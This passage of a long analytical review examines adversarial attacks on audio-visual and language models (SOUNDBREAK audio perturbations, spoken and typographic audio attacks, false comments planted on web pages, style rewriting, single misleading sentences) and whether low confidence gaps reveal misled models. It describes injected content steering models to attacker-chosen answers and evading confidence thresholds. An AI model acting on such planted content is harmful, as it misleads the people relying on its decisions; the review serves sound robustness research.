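Only the audio-encoder and combined attacks fall within the limits. The answer-likelihood, audio-attention and hidden-state attacks exceed them by 0.008 to 0.016. The vision-attention attack has a success rate of 18.72%, which implies a drop of at least 0.135, but the printed drop is 0.036. The randomisation attack's success rate implies a drop of at least 0.121, but the printed drop is 0.046.

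Different test samples might explain this. The success rates come from 2,000 questions, but the preprint gives no sample size for the accuracy figures. Two random samples of 2,000 would often differ by 0.01 or so, which is enough to explain the three small excesses. A shortfall of 0.10 would require a much smaller sample, a different selection of questions or a different version of the sound, unless one of the figures is a mistake.

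The conflict does not affect the combined attack, on which the main conclusion rests, but it leaves the strength of two other attacks in doubt. The accuracy figures imply that the vision-attention attack made between 4 and 8% of the correct answers wrong, not 19%, and the randomisation attack between 5 and 9%, not 17%. We therefore don't know how many failures the mean confidence for each of these two attacks is based on.

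On Music-AVQA, all seven drops fall within the limits, but those limits are much wider because clean accuracy was only 0.807. If both sets of figures cover the same questions, the combined attack changed about 11% of all answers from right to wrong and about 5% from wrong to right.

### Changes inside the model

Sequence confidence describes only the model's output. Hussain and colleagues also measured attention inside the model, which is more direct evidence of an internal failure. In VideoLLaMA2, average attention to the sound rose from 9.01 on clean inputs to 29.23 under the combined attack, while attention to the pictures fell from 15.50 to 13.30. These values are meaningful only relative to each other. The rise in attention to sound extended through all 28 layers. Hussain and colleagues see this as support for the idea that forcing a model to attend to corrupted sound is an effective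 attack.

Some of that rise is by design, because increasing attention to the sound is one of the combined attack's six objectives. The audio-encoder attack is a better test because its objective does not involve attention. It and the hidden-state attack both raised attention to the sound to only 13.55, but the audio-encoder attack's success rate on AVQA was 89.12%, compared with 15.13% for the hidden-state attack. The vision-attention attack raised attention to the sound slightly more, to 14.03, and succeeded on 18.72%. More attention to the sound is evidently not enough to make the model fail, and probably matters most when the embeddings of the sound are also badly distorted.

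The audio-encoder attack did distort the embeddings. Cosine similarity between the embeddings of the clean and attacked sound fell to 0.50, where 1 means they point in the same direction and 0 means they are unrelated. It stayed at 0.62 or higher for the encoders of other systems, so the attacked sound seems to exploit how this particular encoder works.

Results from the speech recogniser Whisper also suggest that the audio-attention attack does more than drown out the recording. The attack's sound turned 56.21% of VideoLLaMA2's correct AVQA answers wrong, but it succeeded only 9.25% of the time against Whisper, which transcribed read speech. Drowning out the recording should have made Whisper fail more often. The answer-likelihood sound, the most distorting of the seven, succeeded 98.20% of the time against Whisper but on only 10.27% of AVQA questions.

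In Qwen 2.5 Omni, attention to the sound barely changed under any of the attacks, from 13.01 on clean inputs to between 12.88 and 13.50 on attacked ones. Attention to the pictures fell by 10 to 18%, most under the answer-likelihood attack. That attack seldom succeeded on this model, so attention can shift without many wrong answers.

The researchers also restricted some attacks to certain layers of VideoLLaMA2. The audio-attention attack succeeded on 39.75% of questions when it acted on layers 1 to 10 and on 2.04% when it acted on layers 19 to 28, which suggests that the damage occurs early, well before the model's answer is settled. Acting on all layers at once raised this attack's success rate to 56.21%. But the hidden-state attack succeeded more often on layers 1 to 10 alone (32.85%) than on all layers (15.13%), and the vision-attention attack succeeded more often on layers 11 to 18 (27.92%)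 than on all layers (18.72%). Hussain and colleagues' claim that success increases substantially when an attack acts on all layers at once therefore doesn't hold for every attack they tested.

### Limitations and later work

Hussain and colleagues list four limitations. The attacker needs full access to the model. The researchers added the sounds digitally instead of playing them through a loudspeaker in a real room, tested only three models on three benchmarks, and did not evaluate any defence. None of these concerns the confidence measurements or the inference from steady confidence to internal misalignment.

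In July 2026 Hussain and colleagues published a later version at ACL, a conference on computational linguistics. It covers four models and adds tests with simulated room acoustics, in which the attacks still work. The highest success rate is still 96%. Confidence and misalignment do not appear in either version's abstract, so the claim was never one of the study's headline results.

The claim has nevertheless spread in a stronger form. *Sound Induces Trimodal Collapse*, an entry in the vendor Promptfoo's database of security weaknesses in language models, is based on the preprint. Hussain and colleagues call the failures difficult to detect from output uncertainty, whereas Promptfoo calls measures of it "ineffective for detection". The entry documents no independent reproduction.

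Hussain and colleagues do not report which wrong answers VideoLLaMA2 gave, or whether these were among the options. Chen and Ghadiyaram (2026) could track this in *A Systematic Study of Cross-Modal Typographic Attacks on Audio-Visual Reasoning* because they chose a wrong answer in advance. They added a synthetic voice stating this answer to the soundtrack and counted how often the model repeated it.

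On WorldSense, a multiple-choice benchmark about videos, the accuracy of Qwen3-Omni-30B fell from 55.72% to 24.87%, while the share of answers that matched the attacker's chosen wrong answer rose from 14.35% to 61.39%. That answer made up about a third of the model's errors before the attack and about four fifths after it. This shows, without any measure of confidence, that the model moved towards a specific wrong answer. But this attack used a spoken sentence that told the model what to answer. The sounds in *SOUNDBREAK* don't do that, so VideoLLaMA2's errors may have followed a different pattern.

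## Does a small confidence gap show that the model was misled and not unsure?

Hussain and colleagues go from steady confidence to internal misalignment in a single sentence. Written out in full, the argument has five steps:

1. If an attack makes a model unsure, the model's confidence falls well below its level on clean inputs.
2. Under the attack, the model's confidence barely fell.
3. So the attack did not make the model unsure.
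4. If an attacked model answers wrongly without being unsure, the cause is internal misalignment.
5. So the cause is internal misalignment.

Steps 3 and 5 follow from the others, so the strength of the argument depends on steps 1, 2 and 4. Hussain and colleagues give figures for step 2 but do not state steps 1 and 4.

The argument depends on what "unsure" means. If it means that the model spreads its probability over several answers, step 1 is true almost by definition, but step 3 only restates the measurement. Step 3 is informative if "unsure" means that the model lacks the information to answer, but step 1 is then a factual claim that may be false.

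### Does confidence fall when information is missing?

The best defence of step 1 is that the confidence gap compares a model with itself. If a model is always too confident by the same amount, the clean and attacked figures both include that excess, and subtraction removes it. Refuting step 1 would therefore need evidence that the model stays confident when it loses the information it needs, not just evidence that it is generally overconfident.

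Grace and Wang (2026), in *Broadening Uncertainty Estimation for Audio Question Answering Across Methods, Formats, and Inputs*, ran nearly that experiment. They tested four open-weight audio models on five multiple-choice benchmarks, first with the recordings and then with only the questions and options. Without the recordings, accuracy fell by 17.8 points, from 57.7% to about 40%. The entropy of the first answer token rose from about 0.058 to 0.075, on a scale where 1 means an even spread over the whole vocabulary. This change is larger than it looks, because with a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens an even split over four options would score only about 0.12. Still, the models stayed well short of an even split even without the recordings.

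These results support step 1 on the direction of the change but not on its size. Some of the remaining confidence was justified, since the models could evidently answer some questions from the wording alone. With the recordings, the probability of the first token separated wrong answers from right ones with an average AUROC of 0.74, so confidence does help identify errors. Without the recordings, the AUROC fell by 0.108, which means confidence was a worse guide to errors when the models had less information.

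*Wrong with Confidence* (Sadi, Tasin and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar comparison with text. In a pre-registered study, five open-weight models were given 142 factual questions, each in a complete form and in a form that lacked the key reference. A question about Geronimo's tribe, for example, became "Of which tribe was this chief?" The models asked for clarification or declined on 33.7% of the incomplete questions. When they did answer, their error rate rose from 39.1% on complete questions to 52.0% on incomplete ones. But the share of wrong answers containing a hedge such as "I think" rose only from 22.3% to 27.3%, a difference that was not statistically significant.

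Over both versions, 75.3% of wrong answers carried no hedge, and hedging separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of only 0.56. The raters counted plain statements as unhedged, and only 2.1% of wrong answers used assertive words such as "definitely", so a missing hedge doesn't mean that the model claimed to be certain. The study had no access to token probabilities, so it can't show whether those fell.

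*A Sensitivity Analysis of Multi-Event Audio Grounding in Audio LLMs* (2026) did use token probabilities to measure confidence, on yes/no questions about whether a sound occurs in a clip. As the clips contained more sounds, confidence in correct answers fell, but confidence in wrong answers showed no consistent trend across models. This is a problem for step 1, because *SOUNDBREAK* averages only wrong answers in its figure for attacked inputs.

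### Overconfidence without an attacker

Confident errors are common even when nobody has tampered with the input. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) examined models from six labs working as question-answering agents. Under its original scoring, 120 of 167 wrong answers (72%) had a stated confidence above 80 out of 100. A provisional rescoring that counts fewer answers as wrong lowers the share to about 50%. *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (2026) found that most of the specialised judging models it tested made 10 to 30% of their errors at a confidence of 0.9 or more, and that two GPT-6 models were clearly more overconfident. The choice of dataset explained 58% of the variation in the specialised models' overconfidence and the choice of model only 15%, so a model's overconfidence on one task is a poor guide to its overconfidence on another.

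In some tasks, a model's stated confidence is not a reliable sign of whether it is right. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) asked six frontier models to judge authorship by age. For five of them, confidence either was unrelated to whether the judgement was right or tended to be higher when it was wrong.

Models can remain overconfident even after seeing themselves fail. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, offered models a series of nine coding contracts, chosen so that each model could complete half of them. The models saw the outcome of every contract they accepted, but at the end they still expected, on average, to succeed more than half the time. On longer software tasks, every Claude Sonnet model in the study became more overconfident as it worked. Still, most models were better than chance at telling which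 tasks they could do.

Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, looked for the source of the problem in six open-weight models. On multiple-choice questions, further training to follow instructions raised accuracy by 3.7 points on average but also raised the expected calibration error of the token probabilities by 13.1 points. Putting the question in the usual chat format added another 2.7 points to that error.

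The researchers then tested whether the model's confidence in an answer depends on who gives it. They presented each option either as the model's own reply or as part of the user's message, and asked the model how confident it was that the answer was right. The table shows how much higher confidence was when the answer appeared as the model's own.

| How the researchers measured confidence | Average of six open-weight models | GPT-5.2 |
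|---|---|---|
| Probability of "true" when asked if the answer is correct | +0.158 | +0.076 |
| Percentage stated by the model | +0.181 | +0.112 |
| Choice of words from "very low" to "very high" | +0.268 | +0.222 |

Confidence in the four options should add up to 100%, since only one can be right. When the options appeared as the model's own answers, the total averaged between about 198% and 315%, depending on the method. When they came from the user, it averaged between 135% and 243%.

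This bias would tend to shrink a confidence gap based on stated confidence. It was strongest for a group of wrong answers in which models stated almost no confidence when a user proposed them, but up to 60% when the answers were their own. An attacked model that has just written a wrong answer is also judging its own answer. Hussain and colleagues used sequence confidence, which is calculated from the model's probabilities as it writes, so this bias doesn't directly affect their figures, but sequence confidence has a different problem.

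### Why the likeliest tokens give a high score

Picking the most probable token at each step favours high scores in two ways. First, the largest probability in a distribution is never smaller than exp(−entropy), the long-run geometric mean probability of tokens drawn at random from it. In the museum example, the attack that confused the model left an entropy of 1.36, so random draws would have a geometric mean probability of 0.26, while always picking Milan gives 0.32.

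The other reason is that the model's doubt usually shows at only a few tokens. Once the first part of a name is in the text, the model takes it as given and may be almost certain of the rest. Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026) found in *Hallucination as Commitment Failure* that entropy is close to zero at most steps and rises sharply at the few where the model settles on an answer.

In one of their examples, the right answer was Saint Basil's Cathedral. The model gave a probability of 0.244 to "Saint", 0.131 to "C" and 0.115 to "St", all of which can begin an accepted name for the cathedral. It gave 0.312 to "Mos", the start of a wrong answer. The correct answer had more probability in total, but "Mos" was the most likely single token, so the program chose it. Easily predicted tokens after "Mos" could then mask its low probability, as in the twenty-token reply about the museum, and the sequence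 confidence would not show that the model had given the right answer more probability.

Such cases are fairly common. In nine instruction-tuned models, 16 to 47% of wrong answers came when the model had given a probability of at least 0.2 to tokens that could begin the right answer, and the share was higher in larger models. The share probably overstates how often the model knew the answer, because in about four out of five of these cases the chosen token also fitted the right answer and the reply went wrong later, as when "Adam" became Adam Levine instead of Adam Smith.

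Yeom and colleagues also found that when the first token was already wrong, its average probability rose from 0.31 in the smallest instruction-tuned Qwen model to 0.57 in the largest, but stayed at around 0.30 in base models of all sizes. They conclude that confident right and wrong answers come from the same tendency to commit to one answer, and do not reflect two different states of knowledge. On this view, that tendency is enough to explain high confidence in an error, with or without an attack.

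How much this affects the audio result depends on the length of VideoLLaMA2's replies. If the model wrote only the chosen option on AVQA, few easy tokens could have raised the score. The problem is probably worse for the free descriptions on AVSD.

### What an average of 0.85 can hide

Step 2 rests on two average confidences, 0.93 on clean inputs and 0.85 on attacked ones. An average of 0.85 could mean that every wrong answer had a confidence of about 0.85. It could equally mean that half had 0.99 and half had 0.71, in which case the attack left the model confident on some questions and noticeably less confident on others.

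With an average confidence of 0.85, up to 30% of the successful attacks could have left the model at 0.50 or below, compared with at most 14% of the same questions without the attack. This limit follows because confidence can't exceed 1, so if a share q of the answers has a confidence of 0.50 or less, the average is at most 1 − 0.5q. The model may therefore have been unsure in several hundred of the failures, even if it was confident in most of them.

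Whether 0.08 is a small fall also depends on how it is measured. Near the top of the scale, a small fall in confidence can be a large proportional increase in doubt. Here, the distance from full confidence more than doubled, from 0.07 to 0.15.

Hussain and colleagues also average over successful attacks only, which can make the confidence gap misleadingly small. Suppose an attack is tried on 100 questions that a model answers correctly with a confidence of 0.93. On 20 of them, the model now gives a wrong answer with a confidence of 0.95. On the other 80, the attack makes the model unsure, with a confidence of 0.45, but it still answers 70 of these correctly and gets only 10 wrong. The gap over all 100 questions is 0.38, and the attack has mostly caused confusion. But the 30 successful attacks have an average confidence of 0.78 and a gap of only 0.15, because they exclude 70 of the 80 cases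 in which the model was unsure.

This objection matters little for the combined attack, which succeeded on 96% of questions, so the average covers nearly all of them. It matters far more for the attacks that succeeded on 10 to 20%, because their averages cover a small and unusual set of questions.

### Other explanations for a confident wrong answer

Even if steps 1 and 2 hold and the model was not unsure, it doesn't follow that the model is internally misaligned, because several other things could have gone wrong.

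The model may have reasoned properly from a wrong representation of the sound. If an attack makes the audio encoder represent a dog's bark with the numbers that normally stand for a car horn, "car horn" is a sensible answer and high confidence in it is reasonable. Models also differ in whether their responses reveal that noise has drowned out the sound. *Investigating Faithfulness in Large Audio Language Models* (2025) tested models on recordings with added noise 100 times as powerful as the original signal. On some datasets, Audio Flamingo 3 still reasoned about sounds that were not there, while a Qwen2.5 model wrote that it could not hear anything.

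Alternatively, the model may have fallen back on a habitual answer. *TAD* (2026) proposes a way to reduce errors in which audio models confirm sounds that are absent. It uses the model's output for a silent recording to estimate what the model would say from language habits alone. Grace and Wang cite a finding that audio models keep 60 to 72% of their performance with no audio, and their own models kept about 69%. In the study of clips with several sounds, a bias towards "Yes" grew as the clips became more complex. A model that answers from habit lacks the information it needs but can still have high confidence, so this explanation also counts against step 1.

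However, habit can't easily explain all of the combined attack's effect. A model that ignored the sound or misheard it at random would still be right some of the time, but VideoLLaMA2 was right on only 3.9% of AVQA questions under the attack. Unless the model often gave answers that weren't among the options, the attack must have pushed it away from the correct answer. This low accuracy is better evidence against plain confusion than the small confidence gap is.

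The attack's own objective may push the model towards wrong answers. One part of the combined attack minimises the logarithm of the probability of the correct answer. Confusing the model completely among four options would reduce that probability to 0.25 and its logarithm to −1.39. Reducing the probability to 0.01 gives −4.61, so the objective keeps improving well beyond the point of complete confusion. But it doesn't depend on how the lost probability is divided among the wrong options. Its value is the same whether one wrong option gets 0.99 or three get 0.33 each, although output confidence is three times as high in the first case. The objective can therefore explain why the answers were wrong, but not why the model was confident in them.

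*Calibration Attacks* (Obadinma, 2024) describes attacks that change a classifier's confidence without changing its predicted label. Some make the model overconfident, some underconfident, and some set its confidence at random. If an attacker can choose the level of confidence, that level may reflect the attacker's aim more than the kind of fault in the model.

Finally, something inside the model can cause a confident error without any attack. In *Why Are LLMs Confidently Wrong?*, Ren, Li and colleagues (2026) sorted ordinary multiple-choice answers by whether they were right and whether their confidence was at least 0.5. They then looked for attention heads inside the model that supported the confident errors. Switching off a few heads, typically six to eight, improved calibration slightly. For Llama-3.1-8B on a general knowledge benchmark, the expected calibration error was 0.049, compared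 with 0.057 for a standard correction applied to the output.

Whether particular heads cause the confident errors is less clear. Switching off only the heads linked to those errors cut accuracy to 0.20, but switching off the same number of random heads cut it to 0.21. Either way, calling the cause "internal" doesn't distinguish an attacked model from an ordinary overconfident one.

Step 4 is true but uninformative if "internal misalignment" covers anything that can go wrong inside a model, including mishearing and habit. If it means specifically that the model combines sound, pictures and text wrongly, confidence can't establish that. The changes in attention and audio embeddings that Hussain and colleagues measured are more relevant to that claim.

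### How much a small gap should change our minds

A small gap can still be evidence that a model was misled, even if it isn't proof. How strong this evidence is depends on how often small gaps appear when a model is misled and how often they appear when it is unsure. Suppose the two explanations are equally likely beforehand, and a small gap appears in 90% of misled cases and 70% of unsure ones. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the model was misled is then

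0.5 × 0.9 / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.7) = 0.45 / 0.80 = 0.56

The small gap raises the probability from 50% to 56%. The figures are invented, but the table shows that the conclusion depends mainly on the second one.

| Share of unsure cases with a small gap | Probability that the model was misled |
|---|---|
| 70% | 56% |
| 50% | 64% |
| 20% | 82% |
| 5% | 95% |

To be 95% sure that a small gap means the model was misled, we would need to know that small gaps are very rare when a model is unsure. The results from deleted recordings and incomplete questions give little reason to think so. An experimenter could estimate how often an unsure model shows a small gap by including a control condition that removes information without misleading the model.

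With the original figures, a large gap would be more informative than a small one. It would appear in 10% of misled cases and 30% of unsure ones, so seeing one would raise the probability that the model was unsure from 50% to 75%.

Testing many questions doesn't solve the problem, because small gaps from one model under one attack are not independent. If they were, five would raise the probability that the model was misled to 78%, and a few dozen would make it almost certain. But if the model tends to sound confident when it lacks information, it will do so on thousands of questions, and each small gap after the first will add little evidence.

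Other evidence can change our estimate more than a small confidence gap does. If the very low accuracy under the combined attack had already convinced us there was an 80% chance that the model was misled, the small gap would raise that to only 84%.

### What the gap says about a confidence threshold

Whatever made the model fail, a small gap helps show how well a confidence threshold can catch attacked answers. If their average confidence is high, many will pass. With an average of m and a threshold of t, at least (m − t)/(1 − t) of the answers must be above the threshold, however the individual values are distributed, so the threshold can withhold at most (1 − m)/(1 − t) of them. The table applies these limits to the averages of 0.85 and 0.93 for the combined attack.

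| Threshold | Wrong answers that pass, at least | Correct clean answers withheld, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 70% | 14% |
| 0.60 | 62.5% | 17.5% |
| 0.70 | 50% | 23.3% |
| 0.80 | 25% | 35% |
| 0.90 | 0% | 70% |

Any threshold up to 0.70 would miss at least half of these failures. A threshold of 0.90 might catch all of them or very few, and we can't tell which from the averages alone. It might also withhold up to 70% of the correct answers the model gives to the same questions when nobody is attacking it.

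## Which attacks leave a model confident in its wrong answers?

Adversarial attacks caused confident errors in image classifiers before modern chatbots existed. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) described changes to a picture, too small for a person to see, that made a classifier change its answer. The paper called the altered pictures adversarial examples. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) measured how confident such classifiers were in their errors. Its attack moved every pixel a small fixed distance in whichever direction would increase the classifier's error. One neural network misread 89.4% of the altered handwritten digits, with an average confidence of 97.6%. Another, which sorted small photographs into ten classes, misclassified 87.15% of them, with an average confidence of 96.6%.

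Their explanation is that these networks behave almost linearly, adding up many weighted inputs. If n pixels each change by ε and the weights have average size m, the sum can change by ε × m × n, so tiny changes to each pixel can add up to a large one. Linear behaviour also makes the outputs more extreme as an input moves away from the training data, which would explain the high confidence.

A model's confidence in its wrong answers depends as much on the type of network as on the attack. Goodfellow and colleagues also attacked a radial basis function network, which is confident only on inputs similar to those it learned from. It misclassified 55.4% of the attacked digits, but its average confidence was 1.2% on those errors, compared with 60.6% on clean digits.

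Image classifiers also made confident errors without an attacker. When fed pure random noise, the digit classifier gave some digit a probability above 0.5 in 98.35% of cases, with an average confidence of 92.8%. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, produced pictures that no person could recognise but that networks labelled with 99.99% confidence. An image classifier could therefore be highly confident even when there was nothing to recognise.

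### False comments on a web page

Some recent language models return only probabilities. Almeida's *Introducing System One Models and Jev* (2026) announced Jev, the first product of this kind from his company TypeSafe, in September 2026. A program sends Jev some text and a question with fixed options, and Jev returns a probability for each option instead of a written answer (Willison, 2026, *Jev introduces a new shape of LLM*). Microsoft, OpenAI and others released similar models within weeks, according to Tom's Hardware's *Jev-like decision models are flooding the AI market*, so the whole group is now called "Jev-like". TypeSafe trains Jev for calibration, with the goal that answers given a probability of 80% are right about 80% of the time (AI Engineer, 2026, *Jev CEO*).

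In *Too Fast to Doubt?*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested whether that calibration survives an attack. They built 1,440 simulated web pages, each with some numbers, a sum or comparison to work out and two to four answer buttons. The attacker could change only a comment on the page. For example, one page lists A as 2 and B as 3, and the model must click True if A is greater than B. One version of the comment states a false result, that A > B has been verified as true, and another states a false premise, that A stands for −2 and B for −3.

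The researchers measured confidence as the highest probability the model gave to any button. The table shows percentage accuracy and mean confidence over all 1,440 pages, with the clean figure first. The share of errors that matched the attacker's chosen answer follows from the reported accuracy and success rates. The last column covers only pages that the model answered correctly without the attack.

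| Model | False statement | Accuracy | Mean confidence | Errors matching the attacker's answer | Errors with confidence of 0.8 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev 1.13 | Result | 94.79 → 36.81 | 92.99 → 83.37 | 99 | 75 |
| Jev 1.13 | Premise | 94.79 → 36.60 | 92.99 → 75.99 | 96 | 67 |
| Jev 1.14 | Result | 96.46 → 80.49 | 95.37 → 86.47 | 97 | 48 |
| Jev 1.14 | Premise | 96.46 → 27.15 | 95.37 → 79.87 | 97 | 68 |
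| Luna Decisions (OpenAI) | Result | 78.96 → 33.75 | 76.61 → 79.35 | 95 | 61 |
| Luna Decisions (OpenAI) | Premise | 78.96 → 45.00 | 76.61 → 54.79 | 78 | 16 |
| Microsoft Decision-1 | Result | 93.61 → 42.99 | 90.36 → 89.29 | 99 | 85 |
| Microsoft Decision-1 | Premise | 93.61 → 40.35 | 90.36 → 78.96 | 94 | 68 |

A false result lowered Jev 1.13's accuracy by 58 points but its confidence by less than 10, and it made Luna Decisions slightly more confident. The confidence gap is a poor guide to how confident the errors were, because it also includes the answers that stayed correct. Jev 1.13 had a larger gap under the false premise (0.17) than Jev 1.14 had under the false result (0.09), yet it made a larger share of its errors at high confidence (two thirds, compared with about half).

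After the attack, support for the correct action fell on 87 to 99% of the pages that a model had previously answered correctly. Support almost always falls when an answer changes from right to wrong, so the pages where the model still clicked the right button are more informative. Support fell on 81 to 97% of those pages, depending on the model and the comment. The attack therefore weakened the correct answer on most pages, and on many it also gave a wrong answer enough probability to win, usually by a wide margin. Li and colleagues do not report how far support fell, so some of the falls may be tiny.

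When Jev 1.13 was under attack, keeping only its high-confidence answers raised the error rate. With a false result on the page, the model gave 910 wrong answers and 530 right ones. A confidence threshold of 0.8 let through 76% of the wrong answers but only 43% of the right ones. A threshold of 0.95 let through 51% of the wrong answers and 4% of the right ones, so 96% of the answers that passed were wrong. On clean pages, 1,091 answers passed the same threshold, and two were wrong.

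Comments giving a false result misled Jev 1.13 more often on the hardest pages than on the easiest, while comments giving a false premise did the opposite. Among pages the model had previously got right, a false result led to a high-confidence error on 26% at the easiest of eight difficulty levels and 65% at the hardest. For a false premise, the share fell from 66% to 11%. Li and colleagues suggest that the model adopts a supplied result when it can't work out the answer in one step, whereas a false premise misleads it most when it can do the arithmetic, because it then computes correctly from the wrong numbers. If so, the same high confidence can come from adopting a supplied answer the model couldn't work out itself or from reasoning correctly from a false premise.

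The comments do not seem to have damaged the models' ability to do the task. When the researchers told Jev 1.13 to ignore all external information, the attacks' success rate across both kinds of comment fell from 62% to 10%, and the model's expected calibration error (ECE) under a false result fell from 0.47 to 0.04. The model had apparently been treating the comment as evidence.

Li and colleagues blame Luna Decisions' failures on its lack of reasoning. On 48 tasks that included an instruction to treat the comments cautiously, it answered 38.54% of the attacked pages correctly. GPT-6 Luna, a chat model with the same base, answered 95.83% correctly after writing fewer than 30 tokens of reasoning on average. But the chat model reached 68.75% with reasoning switched off, so about half of the improvement came from some other difference between the two products. The comparison measures only accuracy,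 so it doesn't show whether reasoning would also have made the remaining errors less confident.

### News rewritten in another style

Singh, Goyal and Sharma (2026), in *A Layer-wise Study of How Style Rewriting Breaks the Calibration*, tested an attack that changes an article's style without adding false statements. They asked three open-weight models (LLaMA-3-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B) whether news articles from three datasets were real or fake, giving nine model-dataset pairs. The attacked versions came from earlier work, which used a language model to rewrite fake stories in the style of CNN or the New York Times and real ones in the style of the National Enquirer or The Sun. Pairing each reputable outlet with each tabloid gives four attacks.

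The models answered A or B, and their confidence was taken to be the probability of the most likely token at that point. Averaged over the four attacks, accuracy fell to between 56 and 69% of its original value, and ECE rose by 0.23 to 0.35 in all nine pairs. The most damaging attack pushed accuracy below one half in every pair, to between 0.31 and 0.41.

Singh and colleagues say accuracy below one half is consistent with systematic inversion, in which the model swaps the two labels. They note that errors on one class alone could also produce it, and that they did not break the errors down by class. Even so, on a test with equal numbers of real and fake articles, accuracy below one half means that the model called real articles fake more often than it called fake ones fake. A model that simply could not tell them apart would score about one half.

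The study also tracked how the answer formed as the input passed through the model's layers. It used a technique called the logit lens, which applies the model's final output step to the numbers after each layer, as if the model had to answer there. On the original articles, an answer emerged around layer 22 of 32. Confidence then exceeded accuracy for a few layers before falling in the last ones. On one dataset, LUN, LLaMA ended with an accuracy of 0.869 and an ECE of only 0.016.

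On the rewritten articles, accuracy stalled at or below one half in the upper layers while confidence stayed near 0.95. Singh and colleagues conclude that the attack suppresses the late correction, but their final-layer figures make that doubtful for LLaMA and Mistral. Mean confidence can't exceed accuracy plus ECE, and for these two models that sum is at most 0.85 under attack, averaged over the four attacks. The 0.95 therefore probably comes from slightly earlier layers. If so, the last layers did lower confidence on attacked articles too, but not nearly enough to match the remaining accuracy. Because the researchers observed the layers without altering them, the study can show where the failure occurs but not that any particular layer causes it.

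The paper doesn't report mean confidence for the final layer. If the models were overconfident in every bin, the confidence gap would lie between about −0.05 and 0.06 in all nine pairs, which fits the researchers' description of the models as about as confident as before.

A separate test compared articles with versions rewritten in four tones. Objective and neutral rewrites changed ECE by between −0.03 and 0.10. Sensational and emotional rewrites raised it by 0.22 to 0.40 and reduced accuracy to between 58 and 83% of its original value. In the main attacks, on the model and dataset pairs that the researchers inspected, the two attacks that used the National Enquirer did more damage than the two that used The Sun, whichever reputable outlet they used for the fake stories.

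The proposed mechanism is that an alarmist tone makes every article look fake. That would explain accuracy falling to about one half, since a model that calls everything fake is right about the fake half. For accuracy to fall well below that, fake stories must also pass as real, which imitating reputable outlets is meant to achieve. Singh and colleagues say they could not exclude the possibility that sensational rewrites are simply unfamiliar and would harm the models on any task. A single model, GPT-3.5, produced all the tone rewrites, and one of the three datasets had only 90 test articles.

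### One true but misleading sentence

Hu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *The One-Pixel of Reasoning*, misled models with a single sentence that was meant to be true. Their attack finds a step in the argument from the evidence to the right answer and adds a sentence that makes the step seem weaker. In one example, some code had a flaw that let an attacker inject HTML into a web page. The attack added a true note that the code never writes past the end of a certain block of memory. This is unrelated to the flaw, but GPT-5.6-luna went from calling the code vulnerable with 0.93 confidence to calling it safe with 0.98 confidence.

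The researchers tested 18 models on 1,000 medical questions, each with a study summary and the possible answers yes, no and maybe, and on 1,000 pieces of code, half of them vulnerable. GPT-5.6-luna wrote up to ten sentences for each item. The victim model saw one sentence at a time, and the attack succeeded if any sentence changed a right answer to a wrong one. The model also stated its confidence in each answer as a number between 0 and 1. The table shows how often the attack succeeded and what share of the resulting errors had a stated confidence of 0.8 or more, both in percent.

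| Model | Medical: success rate | Medical: confident errors | Code: success rate | Code: confident errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-nano | 56.6 | 18.7 | 51.2 | 100.0 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 56.9 | 25.2 | 39.8 | 92.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 52.1 | 16.8 | 82.8 | 87.6 |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 66.3 | 9.8 | 57.0 | 2.5 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 59.6 | 93.6 | 47.5 | 82.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 63.6 | 59.7 | 36.6 | 66.3 |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 59.6 | 100.0 | 57.6 | 91.2 |
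| GPT-5.6-terra | 47.6 | 65.1 | 42.9 | 70.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 93.7 | 76.6 | 92.5 | 94.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1-14B | 70.6 | 72.8 | 98.9 | 83.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | 76.7 | 41.7 | 99.3 | 76.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 68.4 | 44.1 | 92.4 | 98.9 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 49.8 | 13.7 | 90.0 | 100.0 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 48.7 | 31.4 | 97.2 | 69.1 |
| Phi-4-mini | 58.2 | 10.1 | 99.4 | 100.0 |
| Phi-4-mini-reasoning | 80.5 | 42.5 | 91.7 | 97.4 |
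| Phi-4 | 58.3 | 44.9 | 89.1 | 86.8 |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 63.4 | 85.7 | 80.4 | 76.0 |

GPT-5.4-nano is the clearest case of a model that often switched to wrong answers but was rarely highly confident in them. The attack overturned 66.3% of its correct medical answers and 57.0% of its correct answers about code, but few of the resulting errors reached a confidence of 0.8. That is a fairly high threshold, and its confidence in these errors still averaged 0.69 on medicine and 0.67 on code. Phi-4-mini and Qwen2.5-14B showed this lower confidence only on the medical questions. On code, all their errors reached 0.8, so confidence depends on the task as well as the model.

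The medical percentages are probably too high, because when several of the ten sentences succeeded on a medical question, the researchers recorded the most confident wrong reply. For code, they recorded the first. They also ran a version in which the attacker had to commit to one sentence in advance, so there was no choice of replies to record. In that version, the share of medical errors that were confident fell from 85.7% to 60.0% for Phi-4-reasoning and from 42.5% to 21.4% for Phi-4-mini-reasoning. The shares for code changed by at most five percentage points.

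We can estimate clean confidence, which Hu and colleagues do not tabulate, from the average shift in belief. They count confidence in a right answer as positive and in a wrong answer as negative, so the shift is the sum of the confidence before and after a successful attack. The average shift was 1.65 on the medical questions and 1.74 on code. Average confidence in the errors, weighted by each model's number of errors, was about 0.77 on the medical questions and 0.86 on code. Subtracting these values from the shifts gives a clean confidence of about 0.88 on both tasks, which implies a confidence gap of roughly 0.10 on the medical questions and 0.02 on code.

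For several models, the misleading sentences are unlikely to have overridden actual knowledge. On clean code, Qwen2.5-7B was right 50.2% of the time, no better than chance, yet its average confidence in the errors was 0.94. It might have changed some of these answers on a second try even without a misleading sentence.

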